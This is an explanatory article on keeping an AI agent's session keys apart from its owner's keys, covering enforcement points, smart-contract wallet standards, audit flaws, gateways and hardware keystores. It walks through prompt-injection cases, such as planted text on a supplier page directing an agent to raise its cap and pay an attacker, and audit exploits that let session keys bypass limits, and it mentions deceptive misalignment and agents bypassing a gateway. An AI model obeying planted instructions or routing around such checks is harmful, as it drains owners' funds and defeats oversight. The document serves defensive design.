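# Separating an AI agent's signing keys from its owner's keys

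## What is being separated, and what does it protect against?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step, such as searching a catalogue, placing an order or transferring money, and other software carries it out. The agent signs each request with a signing key, a secret number, so that the service receiving the request can tell it from a forgery. The owner, the person or organisation that deploys the agent (some of the literature says "operator"), sets limits on what the agent may request. If the same key is used both to sign requests and to change the limits, anyone who takes over the agent can lift the limits and then spend. Key separation prevents this by giving the agent only a session key, which can sign actions within the limits, usually for a limited time. The owner keeps a separate owner key, which is used to change the limits or replace the session key.

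Separating the keys is partly meant to let agents do more. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, a chapter on software agents that pay one another, that such mechanisms are economically valuable because they widen the set of actions people can safely delegate, and that maximising the agent's autonomy is the wrong goal.

### Keys, signatures and the check

A signing key is the private half of a key pair. Under NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which sets the rules for US federal agencies, the signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to produce signatures. Anyone may have the matching public key, which is used only to check signatures. With most of the approved algorithms, the signer's software condenses the message into a short digest, then computes the signature from the digest and the private key. The recipient's software computes a new digest from the message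 it received and uses the public key to check that digest against the signature. If someone changed "pay $50" to "pay $500" in transit, the check fails.

A valid signature shows that someone holding the private key signed exactly this message. The recipient still needs a certificate or a registration to tie the public key to a name because, as NIST points out, anybody can generate a valid key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States. A signature also doesn't show why the holder signed, or whether the message is new, since a copy verifies as well as the original. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Alqithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, describes a blockchain private key as a bearer asset, like cash, because possession gives control, with none of the built-in limits of an ordinary scoped password for a web service.

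The recipient needs more than the signature to decide whether to act. The owner writes a policy, the stored rules on which actions the session key may authorise. The actions a policy allows are its permitted set. The enforcement point is the component that checks each signed request against the policy, then carries it out or refuses it.

For example, a purchasing agent's policy might cap spending at $500 a day and allow payments only to suppliers A, B and C. If the agent has spent $310 today and signs a request to pay B $120 for printer paper, the enforcement point verifies the signature with the public half of the session key. It checks that the request's serial number is new and its timestamp is recent, which rules out copies of earlier requests. It also checks that this key is allowed to make purchases. Then it applies the policy. B is an approved supplier, and the payment would bring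 the day's total to $430, which is under the cap, so the enforcement point pays B and records the new total. If the agent sends a new request for another $120 that afternoon, the enforcement point refuses it because the total would reach $550.

For this check, the enforcement point has to read the amount and the recipient from the payload it is about to execute. *AESP* (Wang, 2026), a protocol for agents that spend a person's money, requires this explicitly, because an agent could otherwise declare a payment of $50 to A and submit a payload that sends $5,000 elsewhere. The check must also finish before anything happens. In *aiAuthZ* (2026), which places the enforcement point on a different machine from the agent, a gateway verifies a message that the human user has signed, including its one-time number and timestamp. When the agent later asks to use a tool and refers to that message, the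 gateway evaluates the policy and the rate limits, logs the decision and returns a verdict before any side effect occurs.

### Using a permission and administering the rules

Paying supplier B uses a permission, while adding supplier D to the list or raising the cap to $600 changes the rules. Designers can confuse the two because both can arrive as signed messages with much the same format.

Computer security has kept the two apart for about fifty years. *When Answering Is Administering* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026), a study of permission systems in coding agents, traces this separation to James Anderson's 1972 planning study for computer security and its reference monitor, a tamper-proof component that checks every access. An enforcement point is a reference monitor for an agent. Later models made the division finer. Clark and Wilson separated the right to certify a procedure from the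 right to run it in 1987, and a 1999 model for managing roles in organisations separated the right to use a role from the right to assign it.

Separating the keys keeps the agent from changing its own limits, which would not bind it if it could change them. It also lets the owner predict what the agent could do. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that no general procedure can decide whether a protection system will ever leak a given right. An owner whose agent cannot change the rules avoids that problem, because she can read the policy and know the largest set of actions the agent could ever get the enforcement point to take.

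Separating keys also lets the rarely used ones stay offline. A key that signs all day has to be on a connected machine, where attackers can reach it, but a key that signs twice a year can be kept in a safe. The Update Framework, a specification for protecting software updates, applies this idea. Its root keys, which administrators should keep offline, sign a list of which other keys client programs should trust and for what. A separate timestamp key has to stay online because an automated process uses it to certify that the latest update information is current, but a thief who gets it can do little harm. The framework permits using a single key for everything, though its specification describes this as "considered to be insecure". Its design principles add that trust should expire unless renewed, and that different parties should get different amounts of it. A session key with an end date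 and a short list of powers follows both principles.

DNSSEC, the system of signatures that lets a computer check that a website's address record is genuine, separates keys in a similar way. According to slides from DNS-OARC, a forum for people who run name servers, operators use a key signing key to sign the set of keys, which includes the zone signing keys that routinely sign the records. Replacing the root's key signing key is deliberately slow. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* says the new key was published in January 2025 and is scheduled for first use on 11 October 2026, 21 months later. A purchasing agent could not operate at that pace, but if it has its own signing key, that key can be replaced faster than its owner's.

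These precedents support dividing authority between keys. A thief can do almost no harm with the online timestamp key in The Update Framework, but an agent's session key can spend real money, so losing it can be expensive even when it is separate from the owner's keys.

### The same attack with one key and with two

Suppose someone plants text on one of supplier B's product pages, telling any agent that reads it to raise the daily cap to $50,000 and pay a new recipient, X. The purchasing agent reads the page while comparing prices and mistakes the text for an instruction.

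If the agent and its owner share one key, the agent can sign a message that sets the cap to $50,000. The enforcement point verifies the signature, confirms that the key is allowed to change the policy, and stores the new cap. The agent then signs a second message that adds X to the list of recipients and a third that requests a payment of $50,000 to X. The enforcement point approves the payment because it complies with the new policy. Every check has worked as designed, and the log shows two valid policy changes and one compliant payment.

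With two keys, the text still fools the agent into signing the first message. The signature verifies, but the enforcement point has a record that the session key may only request purchases, so it refuses the change. If the attacker gets the agent to put the owner's name on the message, the check against the owner's public key fails. A direct payment to X fails because X is not on the list, and a payment of $600 to A fails because it exceeds the cap. The attacker could also resend a genuine old message in which the owner raised the cap for a busy week. To prevent this, serial numbers and timestamps have to cover policy changes as well as payments.

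The attacker can still make a payment of up to $500 to A, B or C for something the firm does not need.

### Four kinds of compromise

A compromised agent is one whose requests no longer serve the owner. How much the attacker gains beyond the ability to make requests depends on how the agent was compromised.

The planted text above is an example of injected instructions. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026), a taxonomy of threats, distinguishes direct injection, where the attacker addresses the agent through its ordinary input, from indirect injection, where the instructions sit in web pages, documents or tool responses that the agent fetches. In both cases the attacker influences what the agent asks for without needing to see the key. Signing doesn't prevent this, because the attacker has already influenced the request before it is signed. In *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a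 test of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, researchers hid instructions in product descriptions to sway which product the agent preferred. Such an attack ends in a payment mandate that is cryptographically valid but contrary to what the user wanted. Better training may not solve the problem, because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues, whether a request is authorised depends on the deployment and cannot be determined from the text alone. For example, "Raise the cap to $50,000" would be a reasonable request at some firms. This is a reason to put the check outside the model, even if models get much better at spotting crude attacks.

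A thief with a stolen session key can sign without the agent, from his own machine and as fast as he likes, until the key expires or the owner cancels it. Any caution the model had no longer limits him. Injection can lead to theft. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce by agents, warns that an attacker may trick an agent into revealing its credentials as well as misusing them. The model can't reveal the key if it never has it. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a separate process keeps the keys in secure hardware and signs on request, so an attacker who controls the model can request signatures but cannot take the key. Each agent credential also works with only one service. An attacker can still misuse the agent's normal access while it is running.

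A model can be faulty without any attacker being involved. For example, it might misread a price per box as a price per sheet and order accordingly. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* lists a more worrying kind of fault, strategic and deceptive misalignment, in which the model itself pursues something other than its task. Such a model has the session key's powers for as long as it runs, and it may know the surrounding system well. An outsider gains from the fault only if they can predict it. The enforcement point handles all these cases the same way because it checks requests without needing to know the motives behind them.

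The captured host is the worst of the four. An attacker who runs code on the agent's machine can read its files and memory, take the session key if it is there, and alter any policy or running total stored there. If the enforcement point runs unprotected on the same machine, the attacker can switch it off, and if the owner signs policy changes from that machine, the attacker may get the owner key too. Wang acknowledges that AESP's guarantees hold only if the agent can reach the signing functions solely through the policy check. A second key therefore adds little protection against a captured host unless the agent's software cannot reach the owner key or the enforcement point.

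If they are, then in all four cases whoever or whatever controls the agent can get any permitted action carried out, but no others.

### The security property

The requirement can now be stated exactly: no sequence of messages that the session key can sign may enlarge the permitted set.

Let P be the policy in force at some moment and A(P) its permitted set. Let an attacker sign any messages with the session key, in any order, while the owner signs nothing, and let P′ be the policy in force afterwards. Then A(P′) ⊆ A(P) must hold for every P and every sequence of messages. Since ⊆ means "is contained in or equal to", the property allows an agent to tighten its own rules but forbids any loosening, meaning a change after which the enforcement point would permit something it refused before.

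An "action" here has to include its circumstances. A $400 payment to A is allowed when the day's total is zero but refused when it is $310, so these count as different actions. Resetting the budget at midnight doesn't enlarge the set of allowed actions, because the policy always allowed for the reset. But an attacker who could set the total back to zero at noon could get around the cap without editing it, so the total needs the same protection as the rules. Wang requires both budget counters and policies to be kept in storage that the agent's software cannot write to.

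The word "sequence" is there because checking requests one at a time can miss the danger. Fei and colleagues found this in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which lets outside services answer its permission prompts. According to the documentation, no such answer can override an owner's rule forbidding something. That held for each single decision, but an answer could include a change to the rules used to check later decisions. Their safety condition expresses the same containment in terms of what is forbidden, requiring that every action the owner's original rules deny stay denied in every state the run can reach.

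The message also doesn't have to change the policy directly. If the session key is allowed to call another program that has its own authority to edit the policy, the attacker can use that program to make the change. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. In smart-contract accounts, where a program on a blockchain holds the money, the account itself can be the confused deputy.

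The property does not cover misuse within the rules, such as buying $500 of useless toner a day from supplier C, and it does not protect an owner who has signed a foolish policy. It concerns the rules in force, so a permission issued under yesterday's looser policy may still be usable today unless the system marks and refuses old permissions. It also assumes that neither the owner's key nor the enforcement point has been compromised. Fei and colleagues exclude attackers who have compromised the agent's runtime or the operating system, because such attackers can change the policy without approval. Wang excludes attackers who control the owner's phone or talk the owner into approving a malicious request. An attacker who has the owner's key can add X to the list with a valid signature, and one who controls the enforcement point can pay X without any signature.

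## How does a wallet contract keep the agent from changing its own limits?

One way to keep the enforcement point off the agent's machine is to put it on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. A blockchain can also store programs, called smart contracts. All those computers run the programs and have to agree on the results, so taking over the agent's machine doesn't let an attacker change what the programs do.

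An ordinary blockchain account is a key pair, and whoever has the private key can move everything in it. A smart-contract account is a program that holds the funds and can accept signatures from several keys, each authorised for different actions. It stores the owner's address, the policy and the running totals where only its own code can change them.

On the Ethereum blockchain, the usual standard for these accounts is ERC-4337 (ERC stands for Ethereum Request for Comments). In the process *SoK* describes, the agent signs a request called a UserOperation, and relays called bundlers submit it to a shared contract, the entry point. The entry point runs the account's own validation code before it carries out the request.

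### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the firm keeps its purchasing budget in a smart-contract account as USDC, a token worth about a dollar. The agent has spent $310 of its $500 today and wants to pay supplier B $120.

The agent's software writes a request for the account to call the USDC contract and transfer 120 USDC to B's address. It adds an expiry time a few minutes away and a nonce, a serial number the account accepts only once. It signs all of this with the session key and sends it to a bundler. The bundler can delay or drop the request but cannot alter what the agent signed.

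The account identifies the key that signed the request and loads that key's permissions. A mistake in this lookup can undo the whole policy. Quantstamp's *Alchemy Modular Account*, a late 2023 audit of an ERC-4337 account, describes an error that cut the last four bytes off the number identifying each session key. Roughly the first 4.3 billion keys in an account therefore shared a single permission record, and each key had the permissions the owner had last set for any of them. Alchemy, which built the account, fixed the error.

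In Ethereum's terms, the target of this request is the USDC contract, and the request sends no ether, Ethereum's own currency. B's address and the $120 are in the call data, the instructions that the account passes to the USDC contract. An account that checked only the target and the ether amount against its policy would let the agent send the whole balance to a stranger. So the account has to decode the call data, confirm that it is a plain transfer, find B on the list of suppliers and check that $120 is within the $190 left for the day. It also checks that the request has not expired and that the nonce is new.

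If everything passes, the account raises the day's total to $430 and pays B. Without that update, the cap would limit only the size of each payment. Zellic's *Session key maxAmount parameter is not stateful*, a finding from an audit of Biconomy's smart account, describes a module that compared each transfer with the key's maximum but kept no running total. A key with a maximum of $500 could send $500 repeatedly.

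The account also has to check and update the total at the same moment. A contributor to the forum thread *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* (2026) explains that ERC-4337's entry point validates every request in a bundle before it executes any of them. If an account reads the total during validation but adds to it only during execution, two $120 requests in one bundle will both be checked against a total of $310, and the day will end at $550. An emergency stop has the same weakness. If a bundle contains an order to freeze the agent followed by a payment from the agent, the payment still goes through because it passed validation before the freeze took effect. The contributor proposes that the account read the rules again during execution.

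Quantstamp found that an attacker could exploit a similar gap inside a single request. On Ethereum, a token holder can grant another contract an allowance, which lets it withdraw up to a set amount later. Alchemy's account counted only the increase in an allowance against the session key's limit. An attacker using a key with a limit of 10 USDC could approve his own contract for 10, which used up the limit. He could then send one request containing two calls, one that made his contract withdraw the 10 and another that approved it for 10 again. The account checked both calls before running either, so the old allowance was still in place and the account calculated an increase of zero and let the request through. By repeating the request, he could drain all the USDC from the account. Alchemy fixed this by counting every approval in full.

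### The same key and a policy change

Suppose planted text persuades the agent to try to raise the cap to $50,000. The account's function for setting the cap compares the caller's address with the stored owner's address and saves the new figure only if they match, as they do when the owner calls it from her own wallet. The agent calls from a different address, so the function reverts, which means it stops and undoes anything it has done so far.

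The agent can also try to change the cap the way it makes payments, by signing a UserOperation that would make the account set the cap. The session key's permissions cover only USDC transfers, so validation fails and the cap-setting function never runs.

The account must check the session key's permissions because many accounts carry out their owner's commands by calling themselves. The owner signs a UserOperation, and the account verifies the signature and then calls its own cap-setting function. That function therefore has to accept calls from the account, and it cannot check whose signature triggered them. If the session key can make the account call itself, the agent can raise its own cap.

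### Session keys as account modules

Current ERC-4337 accounts often support session keys through modules, which are add-on contracts that the owner attaches to the account. The two competing standards for modular accounts are ERC-6900 and ERC-7579. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on trust between AI agents and blockchains, describes how ERC-6900 divides an account into validation modules, execution modules and hooks, which are extra checks that run before or after an action. Rhinestone's *Smart Sessions* is a session-key module for ERC-7579 accounts. It combines a validator, which verifies the session key's signature, with policies that restrict what the key may do.

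According to Startale's *Smart sessions*, the owner opens a session by signing a record that names the delegate, the start and end times, the contracts and functions the delegate may call, and the value limits. Biconomy also offers policies that restrict a function's parameters and the blockchains the key may use. The purchasing agent needs a policy on parameters because B's address is a parameter of the transfer function. In *AllWalletDevs #40, July 15, 2026* (2026), the record of a developers' meeting, the presenters propose ERC-8286, which would extend ERC-7579 to a version of Ethereum that supports such accounts directly.

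These tools also make it easy to grant a key unrestricted access. Rhinestone's list of policies includes one called "sudo", after the Unix command for running programs as an administrator. Sample code in thirdweb's *session keys* creates a key that lasts one day and sets "grantFullPermissions" to true, which thirdweb describes as unrestricted access. If that access includes the account's own settings, the one-day limit offers little protection, because a thief could install a permanent key before the stolen one expires.

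### How administrative power gets back to the session key

Quantstamp found two flaws in how Alchemy's account handled calls to itself. One let a caller bypass the checks on owner-only functions, and the other let functions run even if they had no validation step for such calls. Alchemy fixed both. In *Rhinestone*, a security review of the Smart Sessions code, Holterhus, Blockdev and Farkya (2024) found that the module did not refuse a call to one of the account's own functions when the owner had set no policy for it. Instead, it produced a marker meaning "try the fallback policy" and then treated that marker as a real validation result, with unpredictable effects. Rhinestone changed the code so that the module now refuses the call if no policy is set.

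To keep an agent from changing its own limits, the account must reject any session key call that targets the account itself or a module that stores permissions, as well as any call that no policy covers. It has to check every call in a batch, or an attacker could hide a change to the spending cap after a $5 payment. Session keys also should not be able to make delegatecalls, which run another contract's code with access to the account's storage. That code could overwrite the owner's address without using any administrative function.

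Only the owner key should be able to install, remove or reconfigure modules, or to upgrade the account's code. A validation module decides which signatures the account accepts, so an agent that could install one could choose a module that accepts an attacker's key for everything. Removing a module can be just as bad, because removing the hook that counts spending also removes the cap. The owner may not be able to repair the damage. Quantstamp warned that a malicious module could block its own removal, and Alchemy acknowledged this risk without fixing it. *Toward Web 4.0* mentions ERC-7484, a registry standard under which third parties vouch for modules. That helps against malicious code, but an agent could still install an approved module with settings it chose itself.

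If a session key can issue further keys, an attacker can create a second key with the same $500 daily cap and spend $1,000 a day, and the second key may keep working after the owner cancels the first. The simplest rule is that only the owner can issue keys. A more permissive rule would let the agent give a sub-agent a key that draws on the same budget, has no wider powers and stops working when the agent's own key does. Ethereum has no finished standard for this. *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* searched 271 ERCs and found none that standardised inherited limits of this kind, though its author, a developer, discloses that he is working on one.

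Even when only the owner can issue permissions, her signature has to cover the identifier of the key that receives them. In the Smart Sessions code that Holterhus and colleagues reviewed, the signature did not cover the identifier. If an owner signed new permissions for key X, someone who saw her request before it reached the blockchain could replace X's identifier with key Y's and resubmit it, giving Y the permissions meant for X. The attack worked only if Y already existed on the same account and its signature counter matched X's. The reviewers recommended including the identifier in the signed data, and Rhinestone fixed the flaw.

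A session key that can sign arbitrary messages for the account can bypass the spending check, even though signing a message moves no money. A contract has no private key, so under the ERC-1271 standard, other programs call the account to check whether a signature counts as its own. For example, *SoK* describes signed permits, which authorise a token transfer that somebody else submits later. An attacker could use the session key to sign a permit for the whole balance and let an accomplice collect it. If the account also accepts its own signature as authority to open a session, the attacker could open one with a policy he wrote himself.

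A session key should therefore start with no right to sign messages for the account. If it needs that right, the policy should name the exact type of message and the contract that will receive it, and exclude anything that the account or its modules treat as the owner's approval. These restrictions must be in place before the key is activated. Holterhus and colleagues found that Smart Sessions activated a key before its message-signing policies, so an attacker who gained control between the two steps might have been able to sign without restriction. They recommended activating the key last.

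These audits cover code from 2023 and 2024, and the companies have since fixed most of the flaws described here. The audits are better evidence of the mistakes competent developers make than of either product's current state. Quantstamp rated Alchemy's code quality as high, but the project's 360 tests missed both of the most serious flaws. *Toward Web 4.0* says that no formal verification tools exist to work out what several agent policies permit in combination. For now, owners depend mainly on audits and testing.

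### Three wallets designed for agents

Three designs from 2026 apply the owner-agent split specifically to AI agents. *ERC-8196* (Cronian and Johnson, 2026) specifies a wallet that carries out an agent's request only if it complies with a registered policy. *ERC-8199* (Kim, 2026) proposes giving the agent a separate wallet that the owner controls. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts* describes a similar separate wallet on TON, a blockchain closely linked to the messaging app Telegram.

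| | ERC-8196 | ERC-8199 | TON agentic wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's key | Key for the agent address named in the policy | One key per registered agent | "Operator" key, stored on the agent's machine |
| Owner's key | Key for the owner address recorded in the policy | Key to the owner's separate wallet | Key to the owner's separate wallet |
| Policy | Allowed actions and contracts, blocked contracts, cap per transaction, optional daily cap, start and end dates, risk threshold | Start and end dates, optional extra checks | No limit except the balance |
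| Who may change it | No rule on who may call the functions | Owner only | Owner can replace or disable the agent's key |
| Status | Final | Draft | Developer preview, unaudited |

ERC-8196 has one function to register a policy and another to revoke it, but none to edit one. In the *ERC-8196* discussion on the Ethereum Magicians forum, Cronian explains that policies cannot change after registration because this gives a strong audit trail. An owner who wants different limits registers a new policy, and the wallet returns a policy hash that identifies it. The agent must include this hash in every request it signs under the new policy. The old policy stays usable until its end date unless the owner revokes it, so if an owner registers a $300 cap but forgets to revoke the $500 policy, the agent can still use the $500 limit until that policy ends.

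The design depends on who may register a policy. The abstract refers to a policy "defined by the asset owner", and every policy records an owner's address. But none of the standard's binding requirements restricts who may call the register or revoke functions. The register function also doesn't take the owner's address as an input, so each programmer must decide where that address comes from. One obvious choice is to record the caller's address as the owner's.

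If a programmer does this and adds no other check, the compromised purchasing agent can register a policy that names itself as the agent, allows payments to the attacker's address and sets an enormous cap. The wallet records the agent as that policy's owner. The agent then signs a payment under the new policy, and the wallet pays because the signature, target, amount and dates all match. The same attack works when the agent and its owner share one key, but here it succeeds even though the keys are separate and the wallet meets the standard's stated requirements. A revoke function that anyone could call would do less harm, since a stranger could only use it to stop the agent from working.

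A reviewer wrote in the forum discussion that the policy hash protects the owner only if "no one can create malicious policies in the first place". Cronian agreed that these functions need careful access control. But the standard now has Final status and, as *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* points out, will not change. Anyone who implements it must therefore add the missing rule that the register function refuses every caller except the owner, whose address the wallet should store when she sets it up. The revoke function needs its own rule.

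Some of the policy fields also need care. The standard sets its caps in wei, the smallest unit of ether, and its required fields don't include a token limit or a list of allowed recipients. Read literally, a policy that lets the agent make transfers through the USDC contract would let it send any amount of USDC to anyone. Each policy also sets a threshold for the agent's risk score, which the wallet looks up under another standard, ERC-8126. The field is called "minVerificationScore", but lower scores mean lower risk, so the threshold is a maximum. An owner who entered 80 to require a trustworthy agent would admit agents with risk scores as high as 80.

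In the forum discussion, a developer reports that he has deployed ERC-8196 on Base, a blockchain that runs Ethereum-style contracts, with nine checks in a fixed order and 19 passing tests. The agent's signature covers the name of an action, such as "transfer", but the standard's execute function does not receive that name. His code works out the name from the call data, which stops an agent from signing for one action and submitting another. He says his risk scores come from a mock source. He had found no public reference implementation, and Cronian replied that one exists and will be uploaded.

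Kim's ERC-8199 avoids many of these problems by giving the agent a separate, sandboxed wallet. The owner transfers a budget into it from her own wallet, and the agent's key works only there. The interface requires that only the owner can register agents, remove them or call the function that lets her withdraw everything. Because the owner is a separate wallet, the sandboxed wallet doesn't need to accept calls to these functions from itself. If the code checks that the caller is the owner's address, an agent can't register a key by making the wallet call its own registration function. ERC-8199 also has no function for editing an agent's permissions, and the wallet won't register an active key a second time. To change an agent's permissions, the owner removes it and registers it again.

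The owner can attach "checkers", contracts that inspect each request before and after it runs. Kim recommends that checkers list what the agent may do, because a list of forbidden actions is weaker. Checkers are optional, and without them a compromised agent can send the whole balance anywhere during its validity period. If several agents share one wallet, any of them could spend money the owner meant for the others.

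Kim argues that session keys on the owner's main wallet invite evasion unless the owner restricts them to a list of permitted actions, which makes the agent less useful. He also objects that policy engines in secure hardware depend entirely on trust in a central party. Quantstamp's findings give some support to his first point, since the flaws exposed an account that might hold all of the owner's money. A separate wallet limits the loss to its balance even if the checks contain bugs, but an owner who cares where the money goes still needs working checks. Few people seem to have examined ERC-8199. *A map of the agent-mandate ERCs* reports that the proposal's discussion thread had two posts and 93 views by 13 August 2026.

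TON's design has even fewer rules. The agent creates its own key pair, and the owner deploys the agent's wallet from her ordinary wallet, supplying the agent's public key. The contract stores that key and the owner's address. The owner can withdraw the funds, replace the agent's key, or disable the agent by setting its key to zero. Until she does, the agent fully controls the balance, and TON advises owners to deposit only what they can afford to lose. The deposit is currently the only spending limit. The Defiant's *Developers of Telegram's Crypto Wallet Launch Agentic Wallets*, citing a press release, reported that users "set a spending budget", but the TON website lists "Guardrails for agent limits" among the features coming soon.

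TON's documentation for agentic wallets does not make clear whether the agent's key can add extensions, which are other contracts that can act for the wallet. The agentic wallet keeps the full functionality of an older contract, and according to TON's *Wallet V5*, a signed request to that contract can add an extension. Andreev, who wrote the specification for this type of wallet, states that extensions can do whatever the signer can, including adding further extensions. If the agent's key can add extensions, a thief with that key could install his own, and replacing the key would not necessarily remove it. The contracts are open source, so an owner can have someone check this before depositing anything.

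An owner can also undo the split by accident. TON's software for connecting agents to wallets uses the two-key design by default, but it switches to a single-wallet mode if the owner adds a wallet's private key or recovery phrase to the configuration file. The agent's machine then holds the key to that wallet. If that is the owner's main wallet, anyone who gains control of the machine can empty the wallet.

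## How is the split enforced when a separate service holds the keys?

A wallet contract can limit only what happens on its blockchain. If the purchasing agent pays from a bank account, signs supplier contracts or sends emails, something else has to check those actions. One option is to give the agent no valuable key and have a separate service hold the key that moves the money or the password that opens the account. The agent identifies itself with its own credential, such as an API key (a long password for software), and asks for an action. If the policy allows the action, the service signs or acts.

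The credential takes the place of the session key. A thief can use it to request anything the policy permits, but doesn't get the key that controls the funds. The owner changes the policy through a different login or key.

### A gateway that checks who is asking

In *aiAuthZ*, authority starts with a message from a person. Suppose the owner tells the agent to buy printer paper. Her software uses a secret key she shares with the gateway to compute a tag from her user ID, the session ID, a digest of the message, a one-time number and the time. The gateway checks the tag and these values, and by default rejects a timestamp more than 300 seconds off. The first accepted message ties the session to her, and the gateway then rejects anyone else's messages in it.

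To use a tool, the agent must quote the ID of the latest accepted message, which stays valid for a limited time. The gateway looks up who sent that message and checks whether the person's role (owner, member, guest or system) may use the tool. By default it refuses any tool that the policy doesn't list. It then checks the request's details against rules on file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of written files, and finally checks how often the tool has run recently. None of these rules tracks total spending, so the $500 daily cap would need a new rule that does. A separate administrator sets the policy, which is stored on a machine for which the agent has no credentials.

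The gateway logs every decision. Each row of the log contains a digest of the row before it, so a later edit breaks the chain. The gateway also issues a receipt for each accepted message. The receipt is a QR code containing another tag, and it usually still scans after being cropped or captured in a screenshot. Across eight kinds of handling, with 25 trials of each, 94% of receipts verified on average, and the gateway accepted none of 25 forgeries made with the wrong key. The receipt covers only the owner's message, not what the agent did next. The gateway also holds the owner's secret key and could have made the receipt itself, so the receipt proves little to an outsider who distrusts whoever runs the gateway.

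The developer tested 15 language models on eight attacks adapted from Shapira and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a study in which 20 researchers probed live agents for two weeks. Each model faced each attack five times and failed an attack if it attempted the dangerous action even once. Anthropic's Fable 5 refused all eight attacks, but Opus 4.8, the most expensive model tested, refused only four. With the gateway in place, no attack succeeded against any model. This was certain because the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners, and the attacker was not an owner. The test is more useful as evidence that owners can't rely on models to refuse attacks.

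The full gateway blocked all nine attacks in a comparison test, while a version that checked the details of requests but not who was asking blocked four. The other five attacks involved tools that the owner needs for her own work, such as a command line. A policy that ignores identity has to allow such tools for everyone or for no one. The developer wrote simplified versions of rival designs for this comparison, so it doesn't measure how the actual products perform.

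For a purchasing agent with a single owner, the identity check helps less. Planted text on supplier B's page takes effect in a session that the owner opened herself, so the agent's requests carry her authority. The same thing happened in a test on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks with planted instructions. The gateway blocked all seven attacker-directed requests that two models made, including payments and two password changes, but it relied on rules about the requests' details, chiefly a list of known payees. The list also blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee, which cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80%. Neither model had completed an attack even without a defence, so in this test the gateway reduced task completion without reducing the number of successful attacks.

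By default, the gateway only returns a verdict, and the agent's own software carries out the action or drops it. In trials with two agent systems that still had their built-in command-line, file and web tools, the model used those tools and never consulted the gateway. *aiAuthZ* includes a program that looks for built-in tools that let the model bypass the gateway, and a network set-up in which the agent can reach outside systems only through the gateway. The strongest remedy is to keep passwords and keys on the gateway, which adds them to a request only after approving it. A payment agent needs this arrangement because an agent that holds the bank password can make payments without the gateway's approval.

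### A key in hardware, and the checks in front of it

A hardware security module, a smart card or a TPM (a security chip found in most modern PCs) can generate a key and sign with it internally, so the key never leaves the device and the computer receives only the finished signature. Sambrook and Sovio (2026), in *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows*, point out that this leaves open who may use the key. Once an agent can call the device as a tool, the device becomes a confused deputy that signs whatever arrives through a valid session, including requests that came from planted text.

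Their design has five layers. Suppose the owner has agreed a contract with supplier A and wants the agent to sign it.

1. The owner registers the agent and lists the tools it may use.
2. The agent opens a session and receives a token with an end time and a maximum number of signatures. The token also contains the owner's exact instruction, which the service fixes before the agent reads anything from outside.
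3. The service applies fixed rules. It checks that the tool is on the list, that the session has signatures left and that the file matches any digest the owner registered beforehand.
4. A second language model, the judge, compares the owner's instruction with what the service is about to do. It sees the file's name and size but not its contents or the agent's explanations.
5. The device signs.

The digest gives the strongest protection. Before the agent starts, the owner's software computes a digest of the contract and registers it. If the agent later submits a different file, the service rejects it within a millisecond. The agent cannot replace the digest because it has no access to the tool for registering one. Sambrook and Sovio suggest using the same method for payments, with the owner fixing the amount and recipient before the agent reads the invoice.

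Often nobody knows in advance exactly what the agent will sign, for example when the owner asks it to go through her inbox and sign whatever needs signing. In that case the service requires a person to approve each signature and treats no response as a refusal. It does the same once the agent has fetched a web page during the session.

Sambrook and Sovio tested the design on three models that tend to follow planted instructions. In 108 trials, the attacker wanted a signature on the wrong document. With the key behind the hardware interface but the other checks switched off, 18 of these attacks succeeded, so moving the key was not enough to prevent them. In another 36 trials, the attacker wanted the key itself, and agents revealed it 8 times when it was in an ordinary file. With the full design, all 144 attacks failed. The ten legitimate tasks that the models attempted under the full design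 succeeded, although the test software approved two of them in place of a human. These tests used a software emulator of the hardware. A real TPM passed the integration tests but was not used in the attack trials.

The researchers also hid instructions in the descriptions of the agent's tools. When the owner had registered no digest, two models signed the attacker's file in 87% and 100% of trials without protection, and in none with it. But the judge had approved all 264 requests to sign, and they failed only because the system then asked a human, who never answered, and the requests timed out. The result shows that the agent can't sign alone in this mode, but the trials didn't measure how often a busy person would approve the wrong file.

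On its own, the judge was easy to fool. When the owner had asked for "contract.txt", it stopped the attack in all 60 trials that substituted "appendix_b.txt" but in none of the 60 that substituted "contract_v2_final_approved.txt". Sambrook and Sovio therefore use it to spare people some interruptions and don't rely on it for security.

The design is also slow. On the real TPM, a single agent waited 1.3 seconds per signature. With 20 agents, the average wait was 31 seconds, and 67 of 100 requests failed, mostly because sessions ran out before the agents had finished. That may be acceptable for signing contracts and software releases, but hardly for a stream of small payments.

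### What the agent must not be able to reach

All these designs need to meet AESP's requirement that the agent can't directly reach the signing code or the stored policy, and Wang explains how to meet it. In a browser, the policy check, the budget counters and the signing code run together in a worker, a background program that the agent can send messages to but whose memory it can't read. The browser's ordinary local storage is unsuitable because the agent's own page can write to it. The worker accepts requests for actions and chooses the signing key itself. It won't sign a bare digest, because a digest doesn't reveal what the signature would authorise. It sends any request it can't parse to the owner for review. On a server, a separate process can do the same job and keep its files under a different system account.

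If the agent can call the signing code directly, the policy no longer limits what it can get signed. The compromised purchasing agent can write a payment of $50,000 to X and have it signed. The policy still has a $500 cap and a supplier list that doesn't include X, so an owner who checks it afterwards will find nothing wrong. The payment may also be missing from the log, because the request bypassed the component that writes to it.

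If the agent can write to the policy store, it can choose the rules that the service checks requests against. AESP guards against this by having the worker accept a policy only if its digest matches one the owner has signed. But the owner can't sign the running totals in the same way, because they change with every payment, so only the protected storage keeps the agent from resetting them. Protected storage is also the only safeguard for the record that the owner has frozen the agent.

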